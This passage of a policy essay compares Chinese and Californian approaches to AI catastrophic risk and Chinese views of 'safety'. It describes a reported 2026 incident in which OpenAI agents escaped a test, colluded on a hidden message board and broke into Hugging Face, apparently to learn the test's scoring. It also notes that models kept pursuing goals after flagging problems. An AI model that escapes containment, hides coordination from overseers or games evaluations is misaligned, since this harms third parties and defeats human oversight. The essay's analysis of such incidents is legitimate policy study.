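The two scales also differ in that China's grades apply to an event that has happened, while SB 53 defines a "foreseeable and material risk", which a developer has to look for before anything goes wrong. The plant would have had no accident grade the day before the explosion, however dangerous its control system was, whereas a model could pose a catastrophic risk under Californian law without having hurt anyone.

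It is therefore fairer to compare California's definition with TC260's system for grading risk, which also assesses risks before harm occurs. Under that system, the plant's controller might get a high risk grade just because of where it is used. California's definition would not cover the same controller because it is not a frontier model, so in this example the voluntary Chinese guidance covers more.

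### The July 2026 break-in, in American and Chinese words

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody died, so neither the accident scale nor the Californian threshold would cover the incident. American and Chinese institutions have described it quite differently, and their descriptions imply different remedies.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). The phrase fits the catastrophic framing because a warning shot matters mainly for what might follow it. It also draws attention away from the damage already done and who was to blame for it.

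METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, focused on why the agents took part in the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), it found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. An investigation of a boiler explosion in a factory would not need to consider the boiler's motives.

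California's account is closer to an ordinary accident inquiry. The state sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In this account, a company failed to control a hazard, and whether the agents had motives hardly matters. A Chinese work-safety investigator would ask much the same questions about how the company managed the hazard.

China's Ministry of State Security gives the most dramatic account. In an article published in translation by the China newsletter Sinocism, the ministry names both companies and writes that an OpenAI model 失控出逃, or "went rogue and escaped". It stresses that the AI acted without human instructions and warns that readers' phones and computers may be the next targets. The ministry's focus on a runaway machine, when an American state described a negligent company, roughly reverses the usual contrast between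 the two countries.

The ministry's account describes the work of one model, whereas METR found hundreds of agents acting together. The ministry also says the model broke into a database of test answers, while METR thought that stealing the answers was not the main aim. The ministry used 失控 here for a machine that acts against its operators' wishes, so the article is better evidence for the catastrophic-risk reading than most uses of the word. But the failure was American, and the ministry stressed that investigators had to turn to a Chinese model to analyze the attack.

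A Chinese company could have a similar accident. Thorbecke cites an estimate that China has nearly 1,000 large language models, and she wants companies and researchers in the two countries to have direct channels for sharing safety information.

Version 3.0 of TC260's framework gives the driest of these accounts. It describes models that broke out of a test to raise their scores, and classifies this as "behavior that deviates from expectations". The framework doesn't name the incident, but it appears to be the Hugging Face break-in. The details fit, version 3.0 came out two months after the break-in, and the security ministry's article shows that Chinese officials knew about it.

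TC260 credits only "industry reports" and writes of "some models". EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) records that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents that summer, and that on August 4 OpenAI reported a separate incident in an outside company's test, so the committee may well have had several incidents in mind. EDRM also warns against confusing a model that escapes from its test environment with one that stays inside but acts outside its task, and the case in version 3.0 is clearly an escape.

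English-language writers disagree about what these incidents mean. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* argues that the OpenAI and Anthropic models pursued their assigned goals and that neither "suddenly became uncontrollable". On this view, the containers failed and the remedy is better engineering. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* counts the same incidents as signs of loss-of-control risk. The institute found that in both cases a model kept pursuing its goal after its own reasoning had flagged a problem.

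Better containers would probably have prevented the break-in, but if a model detects a problem and continues anyway, the model has failed too. TC260 lists the behavior among the risks that come from models themselves, so its position is closer to the institute's than to the magazine's.

Regulators would also have trouble classifying the break-in. China would treat it as a cybersecurity incident and grade it by the data and services affected, and the grade would not reflect that the agents had acted on their own. In California, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes a death or injury. The state's best option would be the clause on models that deceive their developer, though lawyers could dispute whether the agents' secret message board qualified.

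### The dispute over what China means by safety

Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment see growing concern about catastrophe among Chinese officials. Alex Colville of the China Media Project thinks foreigners are too quick to assume that Chinese officials mean the same thing by "safety" as Western researchers do.

The document that best supports Sheehan and Singer's case is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. They wrote about version 2.0, and version 3.0 has since strengthened their case on loss of control. They judge that China still gives more weight to the opportunities of AI than to its risks, "in both rhetoric and practice". But they think that working through specific risks and countermeasures may give substance to what had been mostly symbolic talk.

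Colville's strongest evidence is the national standard for generative AI services, which took effect in November 2025. According to the China Media Project, developers must test their models against the standard's list of risks, which begins with political content. They must use a bank of at least 2,000 questions and update it at least once a month. A body involved in drafting the standard helped write sample questions that treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. TC260's framework does not require comparable testing for dangerous abilities.

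Colville responded to the Carnegie scholars by name. Singer had seen "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and Western developers in the Chinese companies' safety pledge of December 2024. Colville pointed out that ten of the pledge's 17 signatories also contributed to the standard, which was already in preparation when they signed. Their idea of "AI safety and security" was therefore probably the one in the standard. Two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer also contributed to the standard. Their involvement supports Colville's argument, but it also shows that some of the people who write China's content rules are interested in catastrophic risk.

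Colville also tested three Chinese chatbots, asking each in English to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave stock replies about the government's work for ethnic cultures and named no programs. Alibaba's model recommended some but added praise for official efforts. The test was small, with only a few questions to three models from 2025, but it shows that the content rules affect the finished products. Nobody has shown the same for the framework's passages on catastrophe.

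Sheehan and Singer's article on version 2.0 appeared on October 16, 2025, two weeks before the standard took effect. They do not mention Colville, but they concede the main point, that political content comes first in China's binding rules. They argue that officials can also care about large-scale risks. They describe the Party as fearing that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control", which allows for both motives.

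The two sides therefore disagree less about the facts than about which document matters more. Colville has the stronger evidence on what the state enforces today. Sheehan and Singer have the stronger evidence on how official thinking has changed, because the passages on loss of control have grown with each version while political content has kept the same priority.

Colville makes another argument that Sheehan and Singer do not really answer. He notes that the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton counts AI's power to help authoritarian regimes manipulate information and shape public opinion among its catastrophic risks. If Hilton is right, the Party's version of safe AI is part of the danger. The existential-risk tradition supports this argument, since it counts a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe. Colville's argument makes it hard to claim that two governments share a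 goal just because both want AI under human control.

MIRI's list of promising signals covers a narrower question, whether China is willing to coordinate. The strongest evidence on the list is Xi's speech in Shanghai, which refers to loss of control. The list also includes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious but ignored danger. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, said humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". All three are senior officials, but they were speaking to international audiences.

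MIRI can reply to Colville that a government need not have liberal motives to sign a useful agreement. Colville accepts much of this, since he thinks scientists and policymakers on both sides are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks. China's response to a concrete proposal is a harder problem for MIRI. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI. SCSP reports that China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Beijing may have objected to an American company setting the terms, but its support for governance in general did not extend to the kind of restraint MIRI most wants.

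Readers also draw opposite conclusions from the same text. SCSP uses Chen Yixin's September 2026 essay to argue that the real Chinese debate is between control and speed, and notes that Chen wanted stronger Party leadership and did not propose slowing development. Hengesbaugh, a data lawyer, takes the same essay in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* as a sign that China, like the United States, has reasons to want stronger AI governance. Hengesbaugh could be right even if Chen's main reason for wanting it is the Party's survival.

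Sheehan has since suggested a pattern that could be consistent with both camps' views. He told ChinaTalk that the Party deals with a new technology in three stages: "control, harness, govern". With the internet, it first brought online speech under control, then spread the technology through the economy, and only later wrote laws on issues like personal data and monopolies. With AI, he dates the control stage to 2021 through 2023 and thinks the governing stage is just beginning, with the April 2026 rules on AI companions as an early example. If he is right, Colville has accurately described the first stage, and rules on catastrophic risk could still follow. The pattern does not guarantee them, because the later internet laws dealt with harms that had already occurred.
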